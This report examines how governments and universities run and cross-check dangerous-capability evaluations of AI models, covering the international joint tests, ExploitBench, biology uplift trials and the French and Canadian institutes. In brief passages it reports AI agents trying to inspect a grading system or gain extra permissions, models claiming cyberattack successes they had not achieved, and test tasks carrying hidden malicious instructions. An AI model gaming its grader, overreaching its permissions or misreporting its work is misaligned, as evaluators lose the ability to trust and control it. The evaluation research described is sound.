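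The developer also can't see what the evaluator is doing. That is acceptable when the model has its usual safeguards, but a serious dangerous-capability test needs a version without them, which an evaluator could use to plan a real attack. *Auditor in a box* suggests a possible solution. Its prototype puts a second, open model inside the enclave to check private data against rules that both sides have signed, and it can limit the output to a yes or a no. With something similar, a developer could check whether an evaluator's questions stayed within the agreed topics without reading them. The prototype is not yet secure, and its designer warns that the two sides would still have to agree on the rules and on what happens when the checker is wrong.

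For now, enclaves suit private question sets best, because the questions are short, the answers are text and the model needs no outside tools. A university group with good biology questions could start there. Cyber ranges and long agent tests will probably keep running through developers' APIs, under contracts that rely on the evaluator trusting the developer with the test.

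## The international joint tests: whether different laboratories get the same result

Universities that shared an evaluation would have to show that a score meant the same thing whichever university produced it. National institutes have already tried this in three joint exercises, published between November 2024 and July 2025, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods.

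### An international network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income country among them.

After a meeting hosted by CAISI in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, links the new name to a greater emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high standards of measurement in the Network.

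The members do the testing themselves, so the Network resembles a federated consortium of governments. They have mostly used two free software tools, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both tools send the test questions to a model, handle errors, keep logs, and let evaluators run one test on many models.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to compare methods, so they used public tests, including two that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged were probably too easy to show differences between good models.

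One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The other was SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some questions the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model invents an answer. Its F1 score reflects both how much of the correct answer the model gives and how much of the model's answer is correct.

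| Institute | Mathematics, first score | Mathematics, after correction | Reading | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | No change | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | No change | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Chance cannot explain the first gap in mathematics. The standard GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, which fits the margins of error that the UK and the US reported. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is about 0.8 points for Singapore's first score, 0.5 for the American score and 1.0 for the difference between them. The actual difference was 6.5 points, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion comparisons. The true probability is even lower, because this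 calculation assumes that each institute drew its own questions, when they all used the same ones.

The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had used different software to pick the final answer out of the model's reasoning, a step called output parsing, and had set different limits on the number of tokens the model could use to reason. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%. Its first set-up had marked about 133 answers wrong, and about 83 of those errors came from the test rather than the model.

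Singapore might not have noticed the error alone, because 89.9% is a believable score. On a dangerous-capability test, the same error would have made the model look safer than it was. The three institutes found the error because they had written their code separately. If they had all used Singapore's code, they would all have got the same wrong score. Shared software saves a network time and removes many small differences, but at least one member should sometimes score the same transcripts with its own code.

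After the correction, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US's. That is about two standard errors, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in twenty. The UK had also used different worked examples, which may explain part of the difference.

The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts and the US had spent more time improving its own, so there was no fault to correct. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should use the US score of 82.7, because it shows the model can perform that well. The lower scores are more useful for estimating how well the model does with a basic prompt. The Network's members found that the range of scores across several prompts described the model more fully than any single score.

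### The second exercise

The US also ran a general-knowledge test in fourteen languages during the pilot. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but all the worked examples were in English, so the test may have understated its ability in the other languages. The Network examined language differences in its second exercise, which it published in February 2025.

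Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated 699 prompts into up to nine languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, including English, and the institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew.

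Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but the share of acceptable answers was within about 10–15% of the English result for both models. A third model also graded the answers. Its scores looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

Most of the results came from a single run. Singapore repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to use one run for everything else. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test, both on slightly different computing set-ups.

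The UK also tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and on a private French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. Unlike in the pilot, the members had agreed on all the cyber prompts beforehand, which shortened the review afterwards.

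### The third exercise: who did what

The third exercise tested AI agents. The Network published a summary in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cyberattacks.

| Member | Tests it ran | Other work |
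|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The main fraud and leak tests, in nine languages | Analysis; the Hindi results |
| UK | Cyber tests | Statistical software and shared code |
| EU | Cyber tests | Analysis of cyber transcripts |
| Australia | Cyber tests | Translation and grading; analysis of cyber transcripts |
| France | A version with another model and a different prompt for the machine judge | New tasks; translation and grading |
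| South Korea | Versions with other settings and models of different sizes | Translation and grading; analysis of cyber transcripts |
| Japan | None reported | Translation and grading |
| Canada | None reported | Translation and grading; analysis of cyber transcripts |
| Kenya | None reported | New tasks; translation and grading; analysis of cyber transcripts |

The United States was not among the participants, although the cyber tests used CAISI's version of Cybench.

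Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents needed. The tasks mentioned the phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa, which Singapore replaced with an Indian company, Airtel, in the Hindi version. Few evaluators elsewhere would have thought of fraud through M-Pesa. None of this work needed a cluster. But Kenya graded transcripts that Singapore had produced, so it could check Singapore's judgement but not its set-up. A set-up fault like the one in the 2024 pilot would have affected all nine languages.

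Australia's contribution came partly from outside government. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) credits researchers from an institute at the University of New South Wales, the national science agency CSIRO and three other organisations. All five had also worked on the second exercise. A government office can therefore take part in joint tests by drawing on universities and existing laboratories, at least when the models and most of the tests are public.

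### Human and machine judges

For the fraud and leak tests, each of two agents attempted 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request left out a detail the agent needed to act safely. The tools were simulated, so harmful actions such as transferring stolen money had no real effect.

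An agent passed a task by behaving safely. The larger, closed-weight agent passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight agent passed 23%. Two other models also graded every transcript, and Seah and colleagues compared their grades with those of human annotators. One judge model disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%, respectively.

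The better judge disagreed with people on 23% of the 156 tasks, or about 36. Both judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, so an evaluator who relied on them alone would normally have reported that the agents were safer than people found them to be. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A network with members in India or Kenya could find qualified graders for these languages more easily than most central institutes could.

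### The cyber tests

The UK, the EU and Australia tested two open-weight agents on Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier capture-the-flag tasks. They gave each agent ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They began with a common set-up to check that their systems matched, and then each institute changed different settings.

The table shows how much the agents' success rates changed with the prompt. Seah and colleagues call the agents Model E and Model F.

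| Test and prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode, ordinary prompt | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Intercode, extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Intercode, step-by-step reasoning with one example | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Cybench, ordinary prompt | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Cybench, extra reasoning instructions | 9.0% | Not given |
| Cybench, step-by-step reasoning with one example | 10.0% | 7.7% |

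The ordinary prompt did best throughout, but the prompts had no significant effect in a statistical model of all the results. Prompting had made a much bigger difference on the pilot's reading test, so an evaluator has to check its effect on each new test.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, affected only one agent. Model E's score on Intercode fell by 39% in relative terms as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. The institutes had used two other settings to limit Model F to its more likely next tokens, which may be why temperature had so little effect on it. Two laboratories that record only the temperature could therefore run quite different tests without knowing it.

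The full report's summary of findings and AISI's own summary both get this result the wrong way round, naming Model F as the agent that declined. The detailed analysis and its figures consistently point to Model E, so a reader who relied on either summary would adjust the wrong model.

Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts but was mostly repeating itself, while Model F often stopped early. By July 2026, AISI was finding that newer models did much better with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. An agreed token limit therefore needs checking with every new generation of models.

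Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. In one Intercode task, the prompt gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, neither agent could download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser, and both failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Those figures overstate how many failures the faults caused, since an agent can run into a fault and fail for another reason. The two agents faced the same tasks, so the difference between them must partly reflect how they worked.

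A shared test spreads such faults to every laboratory. All the members would have scored the wrongly named file as a failure, and their agreement would have made the result look more reliable. An automated scan also found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks. AISI's incident in July 2026 gave evaluators good reason to keep agents offline, but they then have to prove that each task can still be solved.

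### Repeating, reproducing and agreeing

Repeating a run at the same laboratory, with the same code, shows how much of a score is due to chance. In the third exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were little better than five on those tests.

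Reproducing a result means getting it again at another laboratory, on that laboratory's own systems. The pilot is the best example, because it exposed a fault that Singapore would have missed by rerunning its first set-up, which could have given about 90% every time. The third exercise involved less reproduction. Singapore alone ran the main fraud and leak tests, and most of the changes to the cyber settings seem to have come from one institute each.

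A published result also needs enough detail for others to reproduce it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep logs and record their settings, the exact version of their code, and the company that served the model. The Network's own publications do not always meet this standard. Vij and colleagues describe both of their models as having 20–30 billion parameters, but one of them, the open-weight Mistral Large 2, has 123 billion. Seah and colleagues do not name any of their models, so outsiders cannot repeat the third exercise.

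Laboratories can disagree about what a result means even when they have identical transcripts. In the third exercise, annotators differed over whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The full report also contains two English pass rates for the larger agent, 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. One of these rates may exclude tasks that the annotators could not classify.

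Canada's work on Farsi shows a more serious problem of interpretation, because the pass rate alone would mislead a government about how safe the agents are in Farsi. On the tasks about sensitive information, the smaller agent scored 8 points higher for safety in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the agent was probably just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, since its tools failed more often and it left many harmful tasks half done. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

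The number of questions or attempts limits how small a difference any comparison can detect. GSM8K's 1,319 questions are enough to detect a gap of a few percentage points. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. The problem is worse for cyber ranges because each attempt takes so long. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack on "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. If a second laboratory had seen no successes in ten attempts, the two results would not conflict, because with three successes in twenty attempts, chance would put all three in the same laboratory about one time in five.

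Each laboratory would need about 60 attempts to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 10%. At AISI's figure of $85 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.6, this would cost each laboratory about $5,000. Two universities could afford that, but the developer would have to give both of them access to the model for long enough.

### What closed models add

The exercises used mostly open-weight models, which do not change once an evaluator has downloaded them. A developer can alter a closed model without changing its name. Commercial providers can also serve a weakened version or limit how much text the model can read, and the Network's guidance warns that overall scores may not reveal this. Two universities that test a model a week apart could therefore be testing different versions. They could ask the developer for a fixed version, and each could run the same set of questions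 at the start and end of its test to check for changes. The set would have to be large, since a few dozen questions would catch only the biggest changes.

Random variation is also harder to control through an API. Some of it remains even at a temperature of zero, partly, according to the Network, because the provider processes several customers' requests together (batching). Laboratories therefore have to compare averages over many runs and decide in advance how large a gap would count as a disagreement. The Network recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the experiments before getting access to the model. This would also stop a laboratory from choosing the comparison that suits it.

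Secret tests raise a different problem, because a second laboratory cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree evaluations should be repeatable in principle, but lists what to disclose as an open question. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for dangerous data and ways to get round safeguards.

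The second exercise is a partial answer, because France let the UK run a private French cyber benchmark. Two governments can do that through existing security channels, but a larger group of universities would probably need stricter controls, such as running the questions inside a secure enclave.

### No verdict on an unreleased model

None of the three exercises was meant to determine whether a model was dangerous. The institutes stated that the results of the second did not show whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The third was closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation because it included hacking tasks, but those tasks were public and the institutes studied how settings changed the score. The institutes used models that were already available, mostly with open weights, so they did not have to negotiate access jointly or secure an unprotected model at several sites.

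The exercises are therefore little evidence of whether a network could have tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. But they show that institutes in different countries can find errors in one another's work within weeks if they share code and logs. Developers might object to such sharing when a model is unreleased, because the logs would contain its answers to dangerous questions.

The members have also not had to pass any test of their own competence. In some other sciences, laboratories regularly analyse identical samples whose contents the organisers know, and can lose their status if their results are wrong. One member could set a comparable test for AI evaluators by secretly retraining an open-weight model to have a particular ability and checking which of the other members find it.

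The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, finished their guidance on automated tests and planned more, particularly on agents. Some work has moved to smaller groups, as when AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

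On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It commits them to publishing evaluation findings in a standard format and creating a public repository, which could hold test results and tools. The commitment to publish covers only "non-sensitive findings", which would probably exclude the most important results of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

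## University research groups: what they have measured and how they are staffed

Researchers at a university and the national science agency did part of Australia's work in the joint tests. University groups have also run large evaluations without a government partner, including tests of AI agents at Princeton and of AI models' hacking ability at Carnegie Mellon. Universities already have laboratories for testing whether AI helps beginners with biology lab work, but a small non-profit ran the largest such trial.

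### Princeton's shared test system

Groups that test AI agents have often written separate software for each benchmark, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test harness, software that gives an agent its tasks, records its actions and adds up the cost. The harness can run tasks on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

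The Princeton-led group ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, and used about 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per run. By comparison, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at "The Last Ones". A university that can afford thousands of short tasks may still struggle to pay for long ones. Even on these benchmarks, the group left out Claude Opus 4.1 in one case because it expected those runs alone to cost about $20,000.

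By reading the transcripts, the group found errors that the scores did not show. It used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, then checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases, an agent had found the answers online. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so some of those failures do not reliably measure the model's ability. One benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and some models then withheld correct answers they had found.

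The group had already paid for runs on a customer service benchmark when it discovered that the software driving one agent contained some of the test questions. It discarded those results. A university could do the same checks on a government's transcripts without access to the model.

The project is good evidence that universities can run and check a large evaluation. But none of its nine benchmarks covered cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it doesn't show that universities can judge whether a model is dangerous.

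### Cyber tests from Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere

Two researchers, Lee and Brumley (2026), wrote *ExploitBench*, the paper behind the cyber benchmark that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3. The benchmark uses 41 vulnerabilities that Google had already repaired in Chrome's V8 code. For each one, a script finds the versions of V8 from before and after the repair and packages them with ordinary programming tools. The model gets a short description and the repair, but no working attack. Lee and Brumley also specified the exact version of all other software in the package, so another laboratory can rebuild the same test years later.

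The benchmark has 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. A program checks all of them, with no human or AI judge. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks the agent's answer. Agents must succeed in three rounds, with the memory arranged differently each time. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained a memory address that the agent had guessed or seen earlier, and none of them earned credit that way.

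Lee and Brumley tested eight public models and Claude Mythos Preview, giving each model three runs per task. Mythos Preview took full control on 18 of the 41 tasks. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to do so, on one task, when it used OpenAI's own coding software. Based on the average costs they report, the 2,337 runs would have cost about $108,000 in total, more than half of it for Mythos Preview.

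Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have explained why it chose ExploitBench, but the design suggests some reasons. The benchmark gives partial credit, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing an attack, when it would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. It needs no human graders, which helps when an institute wants a result within a week. It is also public, so little is lost if a developer sees it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes the benchmark's public leaderboard in its data.

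Publishing the environments also lets developers train on them. Lee and Brumley recommend this use, which would make a model better at hacking but also inflate its score. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the public version within four months of the paper's publication. However, because a script builds most of each task, researchers can replace old vulnerabilities with new ones much more cheaply than AISI can build a new cyber range.

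Other university tests involve developers more closely. *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 hacking tasks from a project led by the University of California, Berkeley, has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies have useful expertise, but they also helped design a test of their own products.

### Trials with novices

In biology, the most direct evidence comes from human uplift studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The non-profit Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and one with ten.

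Active Site randomly assigned participants to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked without human help on five tasks that together resembled the stages of making a virus. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and experienced forecasters to predict the results before they came out.

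| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

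Researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of one-sided test. One laboratory would struggle to take 500 beginners, but ten universities could take 50 each. They would have to use the same instructions, materials and marking, as hospitals do when they run a medical trial together.

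Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice from the models partly explained the trial's result. Many people had read the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot cannot teach. The researchers reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants as passing a planning step that needed only a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the models made in the trial, so the 2025 result is weak evidence that current models are safe.

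AI made a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts working without AI. The models often did better alone than with the novices, so some participants must have ignored good advice or asked poor questions.

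The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the two studies together as a sign that AI helps novices more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success. Universities could test the explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task.

### How credible the results are

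These projects had different organisers and different access to the models.

| Project | Who ran it | Tested before general release? | Safeguards | Links to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Princeton, with other researchers | No | Those of the public versions | Free API use from OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon | Only Mythos Preview | Those of the public versions; unclear for Mythos Preview | Agreement with Anthropic |
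| Laboratory trial | Active Site, a non-profit, with advice from Johns Hopkins University and others | No | Safety filters off | Part of its funding; help from staff of six developers |
| Computer-based biology study | Scale AI, a company, and SecureBio, a non-profit, with researchers from Oxford and Berkeley | No | On | Scale AI sells training data to developers |

Carnegie Mellon's access to Mythos Preview is the most important exception. Lee and Brumley published their results on 15 May 2026, less than six weeks after Anthropic announced the model. So a university can sometimes get a restricted model almost as quickly as a national institute, if the developer chooses to share it.

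The biology studies had weaker elicitation than the cyber tests. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help diagnose problems. A study like this measures what an ordinary beginner gets from a model after a few hours' training. The results could not rule out that a determined attacker would get more.

Safeguards seem to have been a smaller obstacle. In the computer-based study, which left them on, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. But that was in 2025, and developers have since added stronger filters, so a university that repeated the study today without special access might mainly be testing the filters.

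Active Site reduced the security risk by choosing harmless materials and keeping the tasks separate, so completing all five would not produce a dangerous virus. An advisory board considered the risks of publication before approving it. The hacking agents in ExploitBench needed closer control. In 19 cases an agent tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra permissions, and was blocked each time.

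The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon groups published their code and their transcripts of public models, which makes their work easier to check than most government evaluations. Outsiders still can't repeat the Mythos Preview runs without Anthropic's permission. Active Site published its analysis code and registered its plan in advance, which made it harder to change the research question after seeing the results.

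None of the four projects was clearly independent of developers in the EU code's sense. The developers' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, and the separate registration of the plan supports this. It would still be safest for a public research agency to pay for such work, including the tokens. The Princeton evaluation cost $40,000, which is tiny compared with AISI's budget.

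ExploitBench has a different kind of commercial link. Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd, and a Bugcrowd blog post uses the benchmark's results to introduce the company's services. Such links are common in academic security research, and the open code makes bias easier to detect, but a government commissioning a test should ask about them.

### Who does the work

University groups can't match the pay at AI companies, and usually can't match AISI's either. They depend heavily on doctoral students, who cost much less but have to finish a thesis and then usually leave. This staffing suits building a new benchmark better than maintaining one for years. A network would need some permanent engineers to keep tests working after their authors leave.

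Universities often do have people who know one subject extremely well. In one ExploitBench run, Mythos Preview used a route that Lee and another specialist had once discussed and rejected as too complicated to work reliably. An evaluator without that background would have recorded a success but might not have seen how surprising it was.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its authors, writing for the non-profit evaluator METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant, and the total is comparable to the cost of some biology benchmarks, such as the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench. Organisers were the hardest people to find for the trial. The METR author attributes the shortage of such trials to a lack of skilled staff, especially in operations, rather than a lack of money.

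A new national institute would have to hire organisers and find a laboratory, safety officers and hundreds of volunteers. Universities with medical schools often have all of these, including staff who run medical trials, but the people with the right experience work in different departments and already have other jobs. A coordinating office could pay for part of their time.

The need to publish discourages repeat tests as well as secret ones, because a new test makes a better paper than a repetition of an old one. Formal publication can also be slow. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which tests attacks on websites, appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference. Lee and Brumley instead posted ExploitBench as a preprint, and two governments were using it about ten weeks later. A network could help by paying members to repeat tests and by counting confidential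 reports as output when it renews their funding.

Security clearance is also an obstacle for research groups with many foreign students, because governments usually tie it to nationality or length of residence, and checks can take months. Most of the work described here did not need clearance. ExploitBench used public vulnerabilities, and the laboratory trial used harmless materials. A few cleared staff could compare the results with classified information, as AISI's staff can.

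Human trials also need ethics review. An outside board approved the laboratory trial and its later changes, and the participants gave written consent. Each university has its own board, so a trial at ten universities could need ten reviews and ten sets of changes. The universities would save months by agreeing to accept one board's decision at every site, and by getting a standard trial approved before they know which model it will test.

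### Answering within days

Automated tests can be quick to run once they are built. Lee and Brumley say the full set of ExploitBench runs would take a few hours with enough simultaneous access. A university could therefore report on a new model within days if it had permission, money for tokens and people free to check the results.

Laboratory trials take too long to fit into the EU code's 20 business days. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, during which developers launched four frontier models, and the results appeared almost six months after it ended.

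Developers' own tests have the same problem. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the company ran before launching Beam. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to make a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. The company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests measure the right thing. If novices do much better in the laboratory with models that score above a certain level on the quick tests, evaluators can treat a similar score on a new model as a warning. Universities could run the slow trials, and a central institute could run the quick tests before release. This approach would work less well for open-weight models, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people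 have already downloaded.

The account also raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. It would need a steady supply of novices, since participants are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory. Undergraduates made up 81% of Active Site's participants, and universities enrol new undergraduates every year.

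## France and Canada: national networks built from existing institutions

University groups can run large evaluations, but few have permanent staff for the work or a government waiting for the results. France and Canada have each tried to build a national institute from organisations that already had both. Canada set up a small government office in November 2024 and gave more than half of its budget to a research programme outside government. In January 2025 France launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal body. By early December 2026, INESIA's members had published an evaluation of AI's hacking ability, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute did not appear to have published any dangerous-capability results of its own.

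### Who runs INESIA

The French government created INESIA to bring together experts it already had, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). INESIA has four members. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers work. Inria, the national computer science institute, supplies researchers. PEReN, a centre linked to the economy ministry, gives regulators technical help with digital services. LNE, the national metrology laboratory, specialises in measurement and testing. It reports that it has evaluated AI systems, including language software and robots, more than 1,500 times (LNE, 2025).

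When INESIA launched, Inria had already had agreements with each of the other three institutions for several years, according to its *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. LNE's announcement *AI* (2024) describes one of these agreements, which Inria and LNE signed eight months before the launch. The two planned an "AI Evaluation" programme with research on testing general-purpose models, test facilities for companies and government, and a regular international campaign to certify models' performance.

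Two government bodies steer INESIA: the SGDSN, which is the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, so the SGDSN can direct it. Inria and LNE are separate public bodies with their own managers and budgets, so INESIA depends more on their cooperation. The government does not appear to have published rules for resolving disagreements between the two steering bodies.

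It does not appear to have published a budget for INESIA either. LNE mentions support from France 2030, a national investment plan, but gives no amount. The members presumably pay most of the staff from their existing budgets.

INESIA also has not announced an agreement with a developer for access to unreleased models. It has no legal personality, so a member or a ministry would have to sign one for it. INESIA did not have Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, since AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did receive Mythos 5 and was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

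### What INESIA has tested

INESIA presented its work at a science day on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) calls that day's publications the institute's first, although France had already taken part in the international joint tests. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, and how models respond to competing accounts of public affairs.

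ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the first of these. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the tests involved a replica of a road tunnel and flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. AI models took control of the replica tunnel's fans. Models also claimed successes they had not achieved, so an evaluator who relied on their accounts would have scored them too highly. Such claims are fairly easy to check in the tunnel, because an evaluator can see whether the fans respond.

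The tunnel test is useful because there is little public evidence on attacks against industrial equipment. On AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, Mythos Preview never reached the machinery. The French result shows that some models can operate the equipment once they reach it. How worrying that is depends on where in the network the models started and how much help they had.

In its announcement, ANSSI did not name the models or say whether INESIA tested any of them before release, so it is unclear how closely the tests resembled AISI's work on frontier models.

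For the other three subjects, the announcement gives aims but no results. It describes the work on agents and the work on cyberattacks in identical words, which may be a mistake. Some results may have been withheld for secrecy, especially in biology and chemistry, where a detailed finding might help an attacker. The work may also be unfinished.

Other French projects concern AI testing but not dangerous capabilities. On the same day, three of INESIA's members and the data protection authority, CNIL, released PANAME, a free tool for checking whether a model has memorised personal data (Lausson, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, 2026). Inria has also started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST, *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026).

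### Canada's office and its two research programmes

The Canadian government created its institute with C$50 million over five years. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, describes three parts:

- **The office.** The federal innovation department houses the institute and leads on policy and international work.
- **CIFAR.** This research organisation, which also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy, funds projects that researchers propose themselves.
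- **The National Research Council.** The government's own research body carries out projects that the government chooses.

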